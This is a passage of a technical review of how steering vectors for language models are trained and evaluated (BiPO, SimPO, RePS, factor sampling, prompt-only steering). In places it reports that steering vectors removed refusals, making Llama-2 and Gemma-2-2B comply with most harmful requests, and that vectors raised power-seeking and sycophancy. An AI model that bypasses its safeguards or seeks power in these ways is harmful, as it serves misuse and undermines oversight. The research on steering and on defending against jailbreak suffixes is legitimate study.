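Cao and colleagues started from a failure of difference-of-means vectors. Contrastive activation addition, the main method of this type, appends to each multiple-choice question the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour or the letter of the opposite answer, then averages the difference in activations at that letter. One question asks whether to keep a hoard of buried gold secret from the authorities. When the researchers appended the letter of the wealth-seeking answer and applied the wealth-seeking vector, Llama-2-7B-chat still went on to advise against claiming the gold. The activations at the letter evidently didn't capture what the model would write next. Their method, BiPO, instead trains on the probabilities of complete responses.

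They trained vectors at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 13 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, for behaviours that include four personas from Anthropic's collection of model-written tests. GPT-4 rated open-ended answers from 1 to 4 for how far they showed the behaviour. For three of the personas on Llama-2, the average ratings were:

| Persona | Training pairs | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
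|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 642 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 623 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Willing to become less helpful, harmless and honest | 307 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

The vectors steer the model in both directions, but at this strength the effects are moderate. On the power-seeking scale, 2 means a neutral answer and 3 means accepting more power within ethical limits. Doubling the vector makes the effect clearer. When asked whether it would want to be President of the United States, the model at normal strength called the job respected and coveted, while at double strength it said it definitely would.

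The largest effect was on harmful requests. Without steering, Llama-2 answered none of the 100 test questions helpfully, and neither of two difference-of-means vectors changed that. With the BiPO vector, it answered 73% helpfully. Subtracting the vector also defended against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimized to defeat the model's safeguards. These suffixes succeeded on 16% of questions without steering and on none with the vector subtracted.

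Side effects looked small. On 1,710 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with the four persona vectors added or subtracted. These differences are within the sampling error of about 1.2 points, so they are not evidence of damage. However, the test covered only vectors at normal strength, not the doubled vectors used in the most striking examples. Multiple-choice accuracy is also weak evidence about the quality of longer answers.

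The gains in these experiments could come from optimizing the vector at all, rather than from the preference loss. Both main baselines compute a vector from activations without optimizing it for the model's output. Cao and colleagues didn't train a vector on the same data with the likelihood loss. They mention Subramani and colleagues' trained vectors, but set them aside because each sentence needed its own vector.

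The BiPO paper compares BiPO with a LoRA edit trained by DPO and reports a much wider range of power-seeking with BiPO. But both methods use a preference loss, and the LoRA edit was trained for 2 passes through the data, while the vector was trained for 20. DPO also trained the LoRA edit in only one direction, so its poor performance when reversed is unsurprising.

### Trials on larger models

In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported a trial of BiPO on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. They trained vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on held-out questions by 16 points. Training a LoRA on the same data raised it by 17.8 points, and putting all 256 questions into the prompt as examples raised it by 4.

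The second version of Gemini 1.5 learned much better from examples in its prompt. BiPO still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but prompting with the 256 examples now reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The vector made the model's free-form answers slightly worse. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result largely negative. They also came to doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, so the vectors may have picked up simple patterns in its answers.

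In this trial, the vector's gain was about as large on the second version as on the first, while the competing methods' results changed. Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore read too much into the trial when they cite it as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. Training the vector with ordinary DPO instead of BiPO also made little difference, as one would expect if the random sign hardly matters for small vectors.

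A later project got BiPO to work on a model with 70 billion parameters. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, needed a chatbot whose warmth they could set precisely, for trials in which 3,534 people talked to it. The team trained 32 vectors on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1, at a range of layers, again with β at 0.1. They used 15,896 training pairs, each with one response that seeks a relationship with the user and one that avoids it. They chose the vector that best combined a strong effect with coherent text, from layer 31 of the 70B model.

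Increasing the steering factor by one unit raised the steered model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. Prompts asking for matching levels of warmth changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The steered behaviour was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points, while prompted models' scores changed by about 4.

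The side effects depended on the steering strength. Between −1 and +1, scores on most of 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's, and at ±1.5 they dropped further. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. This may be because warm responses contain more flattery than cold ones, so that the contrast between them includes flattery as well as warmth. Like the original experiments, this one did not compare the vector with one trained with the likelihood loss.

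Kirk and colleagues had favourable conditions for BiPO. Warmth has a natural opposite, so subtracting the vector has a clear meaning, and a model can plausibly write either response. For a concept with no opposite, such as gambling, the neutral response is already roughly what the model would write, and half of BiPO's batches train −*v* to favour it further. Kirk and colleagues also had more than 200 times as many pairs as AxBench provides for one concept.

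The contrast within a training pair can be subtler than warm against cold. In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the styles of 21 human mathematics tutors. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the tutors' messages, so that it wrote like an average tutor. Each training pair then contrasted a tutor's real message with the fine-tuned model's message at the same point in the conversation. The loss was BiPO's, with β = 1 and no random sign. They learned one vector *v* for all the tutors, along with a positive scale for each tutor that set the vector's strength.

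In the middle of the conversations, a language-model judge found the steered message closer to the real tutor's style than the unsteered one in 58.7% of comparisons. Steering also raised similarity in meaning to the tutor's real message from 0.385 to 0.426. At the start of conversations, steering lowered this similarity from 0.392 to 0.321, probably because greetings are much the same for every tutor and the vector exaggerated them.

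It is less certain that the method captured individual tutors. The numbers behind the learned scales have a standard deviation of 0.106, so a typical tutor's scale is only about 11% from the average, and nearly all of the vector's effect must be common to all 21 tutors. The vector may mostly make the model write more like a person and less like an average of people. Lee and colleagues also applied it at the last of the model's 32 layers, where no later attention or feed-forward computation can process it, so it can do little more than favour the same tokens in every context.

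At full strength, the steered messages were also too long. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss summing log-probabilities over the whole response. If a vector raises each token's log-probability by 0.1, a 20-token message gains 2 and a 100-token message gains 10, so long messages can produce larger margins and have more influence on the vector. They avoided the problem by halving the steering factor after training. BiPO also sums log-probabilities, so the lengths of the two responses affect its margin even when length is unrelated to the concept.

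## Preference training without a reference model

Simple preference optimization, introduced in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), does not use a reference model. It averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, to keep response length from distorting the margin. The method trains a model's weights rather than a steering vector, but Wu, Yu and colleagues based their steering loss on it.

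### SimPO

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$a(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss compares the two averages:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, a(y^+) - \beta\, a(y^-) - \gamma\big)$$

The constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference between the averages, and γ sets a target margin for the preferred response over the other one. Meng and colleagues got good results with β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Raising γ improved the model's writing up to a point and then made it worse.

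If the steered response in the last section's pair has 60 tokens and the neutral one has 40, their log-probabilities of −150 and −40 average −2.5 and −1.0 per token. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the expression inside σ is −5 + 2 − 1 = −4, and the gradient weight is 0.98. If training brings the averages to −1.0 and −3.0, the expression rises to 3 and the weight falls to 0.05. Unlike BiPO's signal, this one fades only after the steered response has a higher average log-probability than the neutral one.

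This difference also appears in ordinary preference training. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred response had a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. DPO rewards a gain relative to the reference model, which is not used when the trained model generates text.

Without the reference terms, the loss needs to average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them. If two responses both average −1.5 per token, one with 60 tokens totals −90 and one with 40 totals −60, so the longer one scores 30 lower even though its tokens are no less probable on average. A model trained on sums has to inflate the probability of long responses to make up the difference. When Meng and colleagues trained a model on sums, it wrote longer and worse text.

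Averaging has a drawback for steering because words that open both responses no longer cancel exactly. If the steered response has 60 words and the neutral one has 40, each shared word has a weight of 1/60 in the first and 1/40 in the second, so the loss slightly favors a vector that makes the shared opening less probable. The effect reverses when the steered response is shorter.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with other preference losses on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the win rate is corrected for length. Mistral-7B won 21.5% of comparisons after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO. It won only 9.8% after CPO, which also has no reference model, so leaving out the reference model is evidently not enough by itself. Unlike SimPO, CPO sums log-probabilities, has no target margin and adds a likelihood term. SimPO's advantage over DPO also depended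 on the test. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, the SimPO model scored 6.0 and the DPO model 5.9.

These results may not carry over to steering. In half of their set-ups, Meng and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt, then used the best and worst as the pair. In the steering data, a paragraph by gpt-4o-mini that describes Westeros as a casino is much further from anything Gemma would write. Meng and colleagues also credit a small learning rate and varied training data with keeping the model close to its starting point without a reference model, whereas a steering vector trains on 72 examples of one concept. An operator can restore the original model by switching the vector off, but the loss does not limit how far the model drifts while it is on.

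*SLIME* (2026) points out that SimPO does not prevent displacement either. If the steered response's average in the example went from −2.5 to −3.0 and the other response's went from −1.0 to −4.0, the SimPO loss would fall from 4.02 to 0.31, even though the steered response had become less probable.

### The positive half of RePS

Wu, Yu and colleagues presented reference-free preference steering (RePS) at NeurIPS in 2025. It combines SimPO's averages with BiPO's training in two directions. They dropped the reference model because, they say, it keeps the steered model too close to the unsteered one, which is also how they explain BiPO's low scores. Dropping it does fix the early fading of BiPO's training signal.

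The positive half of the loss runs the model with *h* + α*v*, where α is a random positive steering factor. Write *a*ᵥ for the average log-probability under this edit. The positive margin is

$$\Delta^+ = \beta^+ a_v(y^+) - a_v(y^-)$$

with the weight

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y^- \mid x) - \log p(y^+ \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

RePS still depends partly on a reference model, because the probabilities in β⁺ come from the unsteered model. It needs one unsteered pass over each response, and β⁺ then stays constant for that pair. RePS uses the unsteered log-probabilities to set the multiplier β⁺, whereas BiPO uses them to shift the margin. β⁺ is large when the unsteered model assigns the steered response a much lower probability than the neutral one, and it is never less than 1.

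The effect of β⁺ is easier to see after splitting the margin into two parts:

$$\Delta^+ = \big[a_v(y^+) - a_v(y^-)\big] + (\beta^+ - 1)\,a_v(y^+)$$

The part in brackets is a plain contrast between the averages. The remaining term is the likelihood loss with its sign reversed, averaged over tokens and multiplied by β⁺ − 1. Only the contrast remains when β⁺ is 1, and the likelihood term dominates when β⁺ is large. β⁺ therefore determines where RePS lies between a preference loss and a likelihood loss.

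The likelihood term also serves the same purpose as SimPO's γ. It is always negative, so the margin turns positive only when the steered response's lead is large enough to offset it. The required lead shrinks as the steered response becomes more probable, whereas γ is constant.

### The negative half and the removal edit

Where BiPO subtracts the vector, which suits only concepts with an opposite, RePS removes whatever part of the stream already points along *v*:

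$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\; h \cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and *v* is (2, 0). For a token with the stream (3, 4), *h*·*v* = 6. Dividing by the squared length of *v*, 4, gives 1.5, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) and leaves (0, 4). For a token with the stream (−3, 4), *h*·*v* is −6, and the edit changes nothing because the product is negative. Wu, Yu and colleagues took the idea from a 2003 paper by Dominic Widdows, which used the same kind of projection to exclude unwanted meanings from document searches.

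Under this edit the neutral response should win. Write *a*₀ for the average log-probability after removal. The negative margin is

$$\Delta^- = \beta^- a_0(y^-) - a_0(y^+)$$

$$\beta^- = \max\big(\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

The full loss for one pair adds the two halves:

$$L(v) = -\log \sigma(\Delta^+) - \log \sigma(\Delta^-)$$

The negative half can train *v* to match how the model represents the concept when reading, much as the detection step does in ReFT-r1. The positive half can't do this. As the model reads the steered response, words such as "roulette" and "slot machine" put the concept into its activations, which makes further gambling words more probable. If *v* points in the direction that carries the concept, removing that direction from the activations makes the rest of the response less probable and increases Δ⁻. Removing a vector that only promotes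 gambling words at the output may not have this effect.

The removal edit depends on the direction of *v* but not its length. With *v* = (4, 0) in the example, *h*·*v* is 12, the squared length is 16, and the edit again subtracts (3, 0). The negative half therefore can't train the vector's length, which is learned only from the positive half.

As measured by the loss, the removal half of the task is also mostly done before training begins. The neutral response is usually more probable from the outset, so β⁻ is nearly always 1, as Wu, Yu and colleagues note. In the example, if removal changes little at first, Δ⁻ starts at −1.0 + 2.5 = 1.5, and the gradient weight is only 0.18.

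LoReFT and LoRA edits don't have a single direction to remove, so Wu, Yu and colleagues keep the same margin but replace removal with a random negative steering factor. The two can have quite different effects. If one of LoReFT's coordinates is 3 and its target is 10, a factor of −1 moves it to −4 and a factor of −2 moves it to −11, whereas removal would set it to 0. The low-rank version is therefore closer to BiPO's reversal than the vector version is. The same mismatch arises with the vector version, which they train with removal but subtract to suppress concepts after training.

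### How close RePS comes to a likelihood loss

The formula for β⁺ is ambiguous about whether its log-probabilities are sums or averages. As printed, they are sums over the whole response, because they lack the division by length that is written out in the margin. Wu, Yu and colleagues print β⁺ this way in both the main text and the appendix. Applying both readings to the 60-token and 40-token pair, a calculation they don't give, shows how much the difference matters.

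| | β⁺ from averages | β⁺ from sums, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| β⁺ | 1.5 | 110 |
| Margin at the start (averages −2.5 and −1.0) | −2.75 | −274 |
| Gradient weight at the start | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Margin later (averages −1.0 and −3.0) | 1.5 | −107 |
| Gradient weight later | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Change in margin if damage lowers both averages by 1 | −0.5 | −109 |

With averages, RePS behaves like a preference loss. Its signal is strong at first and fades once the steered response is well ahead, but it lasts longer than BiPO's. In the last section's example, BiPO's weight had dropped to 0.007 when the two responses reached −120 and −60, whereas RePS would still have a weight of 0.82.

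With sums, the logistic function hardly matters. If the neutral response stays at −3.0 per token, the margin reaches zero only when the steered response averages −0.027, which means a typical probability of 97% for every token. A single vector can't get 72 different responses anywhere near that. The weight therefore stays at 1, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_v L^+ \approx -\left[\frac{110}{60}\,\nabla_v \log p_v(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{40}\,\nabla_v \log p_v(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

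The coefficients are 1.83 and 0.025, so the steered response counts 73 times as much as the neutral one, and the loss is effectively a likelihood loss with a weak contrast term. The negative half also becomes negligible, because its coefficient on the steered response is about 0.003, roughly 600 times smaller than the positive half's.

The two readings also imply different side effects. With sums, a drop of 0.1 in the steered response's average needs a drop of 11 in the neutral response's average to offset it, so displacement is practically impossible. The loss also heavily penalizes a vector that damages ordinary words in both responses, which restores the protection for fluency that a plain contrast lacks. With averages, a drop of 0.15 in the neutral response is enough to offset the same 0.1 drop, and the loss penalizes general damage to the text only lightly.

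Even with sums, RePS would not match the ordinary likelihood loss, because β⁺ differs from pair to pair. A pair with a gap of 110 would get 5.5 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 20, so training would concentrate on the responses that are hardest to produce. But the gap also depends on length. If the neutral response had 160 tokens at the same average of −1.0, its total would be −160. β⁺ would then fall from 110 to 1 and β⁻ would rise to 10, even though the steered response was as improbable as before. Using sums in the weight would therefore bring back the dependence on length that the averages in the margin were supposed to remove.

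### Which version the experiments used

The instructions published with Wu, Yu and colleagues' code cover how to generate preference data and where to find the settings for some experiments, but not how the program computes β⁺. Both readings remain possible unless someone checks the loss code, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

A later study of refusal provides some evidence that the gap in β⁺ is a difference between sums rather than averages. Cheng and colleagues trained refusal vectors with only the positive half of RePS and multiplied the gap by a constant, φ. They tried only two values, choosing 0.02 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.00001 for Llama-3.2-3B. If the gap is a difference between sums, φ = 0.02 turns a gap of 110 into a sensible weight of 2.2. If it is a difference between averages, either value would shrink it so much that β⁺ would always be 1, and there would be no reason to tune φ.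 (As printed, φ multiplies only the second log-probability, which would also leave β⁺ at 1 in nearly every case. This is probably a misprint, since Cheng and colleagues mention that the loss depends on φ.) However, Cheng and colleagues may have followed the published formula rather than the original code.

The evidence for averages is that Wu, Yu and colleagues tried training without the negative half and rejected the idea after comparing performance. With sums, the negative half would contribute so little for a pair like the one above that removing it should make almost no difference. But the negative half could still matter with sums if many neutral responses were much longer than the steered ones, or the difference they saw could have been noise.

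Whether β⁺ uses averages or sums affects how to interpret the AxBench comparisons. If it uses averages, a better score for RePS than for the likelihood loss is evidence that contrasting two responses helps. If it uses sums, both methods mainly raise the probability of the steered responses, and an advantage for RePS would more likely come from how it weights the pairs or from differences in training. A run with β⁺ fixed at 1 would be a much cleaner test because it would leave only the contrast.

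Cheng and colleagues nearly ran this version. At φ = 0.00001, β⁺ is 1 for any gap below 100,000, so they trained their Llama vector on the plain difference between averages. For their Gemma vector, the weight was above 1 only for gaps above 50. They also found that training worked much better on the first 64 tokens of each response than on all 512, probably because a refusal is usually clear from its opening words. Cutting both responses to the same length also removes any imbalance from dividing by different numbers of tokens.

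The vectors trained without the negative half still worked in reverse. Subtracting the preference vector made Gemma-2-2B comply with 80% of harmful test requests, compared with none when unsteered. But refusal has a natural opposite, so the negative half may still be needed for concepts such as gambling, which don't.

Bao and colleagues call the preference loss in their prompt-only experiments "SimPO" and list the published RePS scores under the same heading. The name suggests a loss with only the positive half, since SimPO has no removal edit, but it doesn't confirm this or show whether they kept β⁺. Their results are therefore evidence about this family of preference losses rather than about RePS exactly as Wu, Yu and colleagues define it.

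### What Wu, Yu and colleagues tried and dropped

Besides leaving out the negative half, Wu, Yu and colleagues tried adding training pairs in which the prompt asked for the concept but the preferred answer didn't contain it, so that there would be a concept to remove. They tried both plain commands, such as an instruction to mention apple trees, and prompts in which another language model had blended the concept into the original request. The final method uses neither kind of prompt.

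Wu, Yu and colleagues also tried changing where and how strongly the vector acts. In one trial, a small trained layer set a steering factor for each token, and in another, each token's factor was picked from a short list. Both were meant to reduce the damage from steering every token equally, but the gains were insignificant and the extra parts slowed the model down. Other trials switched the vector off after a certain number of tokens, raised or lowered its strength on a schedule, or applied it only when a probe detected too little of the concept. Adding random noise to the vector during both training and generation helped slightly, but the researchers judged the overall gains negligible.

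They also tried to improve the data. After a first round of training, they looked for prompts on which the steered model did badly, then had another language model analyze the failures and generate new examples for the next round. This took a lot of computation and brought minimal gains.

The evidence for these negative results is limited. Wu, Yu and colleagues report no scores for them, and they chose their design using a development set of only three concepts: gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal cases. Repeated runs of the same set-up could differ by 0.05, so they could easily have missed a small improvement.

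The development set may also slightly favor RePS. It was chosen by training RePS vectors for ten random concepts and keeping the three concepts whose scores best followed the average across steering factors. Every loss was tuned on these three. Concepts that are typical under RePS may be less typical under the likelihood loss, although nothing suggests that the effect was large.

### The cost of pairs

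The 72 pairs per concept require only 72 new neutral responses, since AxBench supplies the steered ones. At AxBench's estimated prices, the new responses would cost about 0.4 cents per concept, or $2 for 500 concepts.

Which model writes the neutral responses matters more. The published command for generating preference data takes the name of a Gemma model as one of its settings, which suggests that Gemma wrote them, while gpt-4o-mini wrote the steered ones. If so, the responses in each pair also differ because different models wrote them, and the subtraction would no longer cancel gpt-4o-mini's habits. It could even add to their effect, because making Gemma's usual lists and headings less probable pushes the vector in much the same direction as making gpt-4o-mini's paragraphs more probable.

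Bao and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini write the neutral responses as well, so their pairs should isolate the concept better. Cheng and colleagues had each model write both sides of its own pairs. To get refusals of harmless requests, they told the model to treat the requests as dangerous. To get answers to harmful ones, they steered the model with a difference-of-means vector. They then removed the failures by hand, which would be slow for 500 concepts. A vector trained on text from a steered model may also partly reproduce the vector used to steer that model.

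The larger drawback of RePS is that it takes more computation. The likelihood loss runs the model once on each steered response, while RePS runs it on both responses under both edits, for four passes per pair. The best settings for Gemma-2-2B also used 18 rounds through the data with RePS and 6 with the likelihood loss. Training one vector therefore took 5,184 passes with RePS and 432 with the likelihood loss, a 12-fold difference, not counting the unsteered passes for the weights. On Gemma-3-12B, RePS used 12 rounds and the likelihood loss used 18, so the ratio was below 3.

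Training still takes little time: Wu, Yu and colleagues report 5 to 8 minutes per concept with RePS, so 500 concepts take roughly 40 to 70 hours if run one after another. But the difference in training length complicates the comparison of losses. Both losses were tuned over 6, 12 or 18 rounds, and on Gemma-2-2B the likelihood loss did best with 6 and RePS with 18, so either might have scored higher outside that range. Cheng and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, with their best preference vectors coming from the first or second round and their best likelihood vectors from the eighth or ninth.

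## Setting the steering strength and position during training

Neither kind of loss determines how strongly a steering direction acts during training, or which tokens it acts on. These choices can change a score by more than the loss does. On one set of Gemma-2-9B concepts, the likelihood loss scored 0.02 with AxBench's fixed factor of 1 and 0.79 with the random factors that Wu, Yu and colleagues used, although the factor may not explain the whole difference. For BiPO, they list 1 as the only training factor, apart from its sign. BiPO scored 0.22 on the same concepts, which is well above the first likelihood score and well below the second.

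### Matching the size of the stream

Later layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so a vector's effect depends on its length relative to the stream's. Suppose a token's stream has length 300. Adding a vector of length 3 at a right angle to the stream turns it by about half a degree, which will hardly affect later layers, while adding one of length 300 turns it by 45 degrees.

When the factor α is fixed at 1, the learning rate determines how fast the vector *v* can grow to a useful length. Because Adam rescales the gradients, each number in *v* changes by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large the gradient is. A higher α therefore multiplies the effect of each step on α*v* without making *v* itself change faster. Training at a factor of 10 with a learning rate of 0.04 is nearly the same as training at a factor of 1 with a learning rate of 0.4, if the starting vectors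 match.

The limit can be tight, as in the likelihood runs on Gemma-2-2B. These use 36 updates with a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.04 to zero, so each number in *v* can move by about 0.72 in total. Since *v* has some 2,000 numbers, its length can reach at most about 32. Wu, Yu and colleagues report learned lengths of roughly 20 to 30 across their settings, but their choice of factors implies that the stream's length is often in the hundreds, so adding such a vector at a factor of 1 would push the stream only weakly.

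Raising the steering factor after training lengthens the vector without changing its direction. If the factor was small during training, the vector points in the direction that works best at low strength, and a different direction may work better at full strength.

The same problem arises outside language models. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) describes training steering vectors for speech-recognition models, with the vectors initialized at zero. Models with larger activations needed a higher learning rate for steering to have any effect. The rate was 0.05 for HuBERT and 0.001 for wav2vec 2.0.

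### Drawing the factor at random

Factor sampling makes the vector act at a useful strength from early in training. At each step, the program draws α from a fixed list and applies α*v*. The list is the even numbers from 2 to 20 for Gemma-2 and the multiples of 20 from 20 to 200 for Gemma-3. Wu, Yu and colleagues chose these values so that the length of α*v* would roughly match the stream's typical length. With vectors of length 20 to 30, the edits have lengths from 40 to 600 in Gemma-2 and from 400 to 6,000 in Gemma-3. LoRA and LoReFT edits use smaller factors, from 0.2 to 2.

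Sampling the steering factor has two effects. The average factor for Gemma-2 is 11, so the edit grows about 11 times as fast as it would at a factor of 1. The factor also varies, so the same direction has to lower the loss at both weak and strong settings, which should help when someone later chooses a factor. Training at a fixed factor of 11 would separate the two effects.

Without factor sampling, steering scores varied much more from one tuning run to the next. This affects comparisons between losses because each loss is judged by the best of a limited number of tuning runs (72 on Gemma-2). If most settings fail, which loss scores higher depends partly on whether each search happened to include a good setting. Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore applied factor sampling to the likelihood loss as well as to RePS.

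The list of factors still has to suit the model. Bao and colleagues trained vectors in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B with factors from 20 to 200, and the vectors scored 0.80 with the likelihood loss and 0.95 with RePS. When they tried factors from 60 to 600 during tuning, the scores were about 0.41 and 0.56. Both scores were about 0.39 lower with the larger factors, a drop more than twice the difference between the losses, although the tuning runs may have used different concepts.

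With sampling, the factor to use in practice must also be chosen after training. AxBench chooses it from the scores on five instructions per concept, which adds noise. Bao and colleagues repeated the choice for RePS vectors in Gemma-2-9B with different random splits of the ten test instructions. The overall score ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, averaging 0.88. Choosing each factor on all ten instructions raised the score to 1.02. That figure is too optimistic because the same answers were used to choose the factor and to compute the score, but it suggests that choosing from five answers often gives a poor factor.

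### Learning the factor with the direction

Joint training, the alternative that Bao and colleagues propose, treats α as one more trainable number. The gradient for *v* is still α*G*, where *G* is the sum of the gradients at all the steered tokens, and α now gets a gradient of its own:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = G \cdot v$$

The loss enters only through *G*, so the method works with either kind.

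Since only the product α*v* affects the model, splitting it into two trainable parts may seem pointless. But the split changes how fast the product moves, and the two learning rates have to suit each other. Bao and colleagues work out how by asking what happens as the model's width *n* grows. One training step changes the edit by

$$\Delta(\alpha v) = \Delta\alpha \cdot v \;+\; \alpha \cdot \Delta v \;+\; \Delta\alpha \cdot \Delta v$$

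They assume that the numbers in the stream stay about the same size in wider models. The numbers in α*v* should then stay about the same size too, or the edit would either become negligible or overwhelm the stream. They also require each of the three terms to stay the same size, so that both α and *v* keep contributing to the learning.

Under Adam, Δα is about as large as α's learning rate, and each number in Δ*v* is about as large as *v*'s learning rate. The third term therefore stays constant as the width grows only if the product of the two learning rates does. The first two terms also limit the starting values, so neither α nor the numbers in *v* should start on a larger scale than their own learning rate.

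This leaves many possible pairs of learning rates. Bao and colleagues pick one by initializing *v* randomly in the standard way, with entries that shrink as 1/√*n* as the width *n* grows. The direction's learning rate then shrinks as 1/√*n*, while the starting factor and its learning rate grow as √*n*. Going from a width of 2,500 to 10,000 would halve the direction's learning rate and double the factor's.

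The constants still need tuning. The factor α starts at β√*n*, where *n* is the width and β is unrelated to the β in the preference losses. The direction *v* starts with a length of about √λ. With *n* = 2,500, β = 2 and λ = 1, α starts at 100 and *v* has a length of about 1, so the edit has a length of about 100 before any training. In trials with ten concepts on each of three models, concept scores were highest when β was above 1 and the factor had a higher learning rate than the direction.

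The experiments support larger starting factors better than they support the scaling law. In those trials the direction's learning rate was 0.04 for all three models, although under the law it should be lower for the wider ones. The final settings for the factor's learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 20, and the lowest is below the direction's rate, contrary to the recommendation. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that if α*v* were trained as a single vector, its learning rate wouldn't need to change with width. They consider this too little guidance, but it would also leave fewer settings to tune. Their fixed-factor scores come from AxBench's original runs, so they don't show how a factor of 1 would perform with a well-chosen learning rate.

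Joint training removes the search for a factor after training. Bao and colleagues estimate that it requires up to 768 extra tuning runs, once per model and layer, while factor selection requires testing 14 factors for every vector. If a tuning run and a factor test take the same compute, the break-even point is about 55 concepts (768/14). But a tuning run includes training, while a factor test needs only ten short answers. If a tuning run takes ten times as much compute, the break-even point is nearer 550 concepts.

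Joint training had a higher overall score than factor sampling with selection in five of six comparisons, and it narrowed the gap between the losses. In the comparisons for the preference loss, the loss itself also differs. Bao and colleagues train their "SimPO" vectors with only the positive half of RePS, because they don't aim to suppress concepts, whereas the vectors with sampled factors use both halves.

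Learning the scaling factor during training doesn't guarantee a good one. Lee and colleagues trained their tutors' scales together with the direction but still had to halve the strength afterwards. Joint training also doesn't ensure that two losses produce equally strong steering vectors. If a preference loss produces a longer α*v* than the likelihood loss, that vector may express the concept more fully and do more damage just because it is longer.

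### Steering only the prompt

Under full-sequence steering, the vector alters each new token as well as the earlier tokens from which the model computes it. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) warn in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that small changes can compound in this way until the text deteriorates.

Prompt-only steering adds the vector to a few prompt tokens and makes no further edits while the model generates the answer. The vector still affects the answer through attention. At each layer, the program stores a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token's query with the stored keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Adding the vector to a prompt token changes that token's keys and values in all later layers, and every token of the answer can use them. If the last prompt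 token is steered, the vector also affects the first token of the answer directly, because the model predicts it from the last prompt token's residual stream.

Bao and colleagues recommend the version that steers the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. In Gemma's chat format, the first two mark the start of the text and the start of a turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break. None of them belongs to the user's instruction. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the first two have the same altered keys and values in every conversation. The last two come after the instruction, so their activations depend on it.

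Bao and colleagues compared positions on ten concepts per model, with joint training and three random seeds. Some of the results were:

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B: overall, concept | Gemma-2-9B: overall, concept | Qwen2.5-32B: overall, concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.86, 1.17 | 0.93, 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54, 1.12 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.58 |
| First four | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.97 |
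| Last four | 0.69, 0.83 | 0.77, 1.03 | 1.08, 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.92, 1.14 | 1.16, 1.33 |
| First four and last four | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.89, 1.09 | 1.13, 1.30 |

Steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept score on every model, so a model can express a concept strongly without any edit to the answer's own tokens. But steering the whole prompt also gave the lowest overall score on two of the models, and on Gemma-2-9B it tied for the lowest with steering only the last two tokens. Bao and colleagues suggest that editing the whole prompt shifts attention towards the concept and away from the instruction.

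Position also affects how well the model follows the request. The first few tokens contain only formatting, and all but the very first receive little attention, which would explain why steering them alone gives low concept scores. The last few come right before the answer and influence it more. Steering both ends worked best overall, but the number of tokens mattered little, with two at each end scoring only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than four. The best overall score and the best concept score in the table come from separate searches over settings, so the two numbers in a cell may belong to different vectors.

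Prompt-only steering may do less damage because it changes the model's attention less. Bao and colleagues compared attention maps for the two methods in Gemma-2-2B, using a request for a cake recipe and a steering vector for dates and publication details. When the vector acted on every token, three of the eight attention heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the instruction. When it acted on only four tokens, the attention pattern stayed close to the unsteered model's. This is a single example, but it agrees with the much smaller losses in benchmark accuracy under prompt-only steering.

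Prompt-only vectors need their own training, because a direction trained on the full sequence doesn't transfer well to four tokens. They also tend to be longer, with lengths of 10 to 40 before multiplication by the factor, while full-sequence vectors are mostly shorter than 10, perhaps because four edits need to have as much effect as more than a hundred. For a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer, steering only four tokens reduces the computation used for steering 37-fold. This hardly matters in practice, since adding a vector at every token takes less than a millionth of the model's normal computation.

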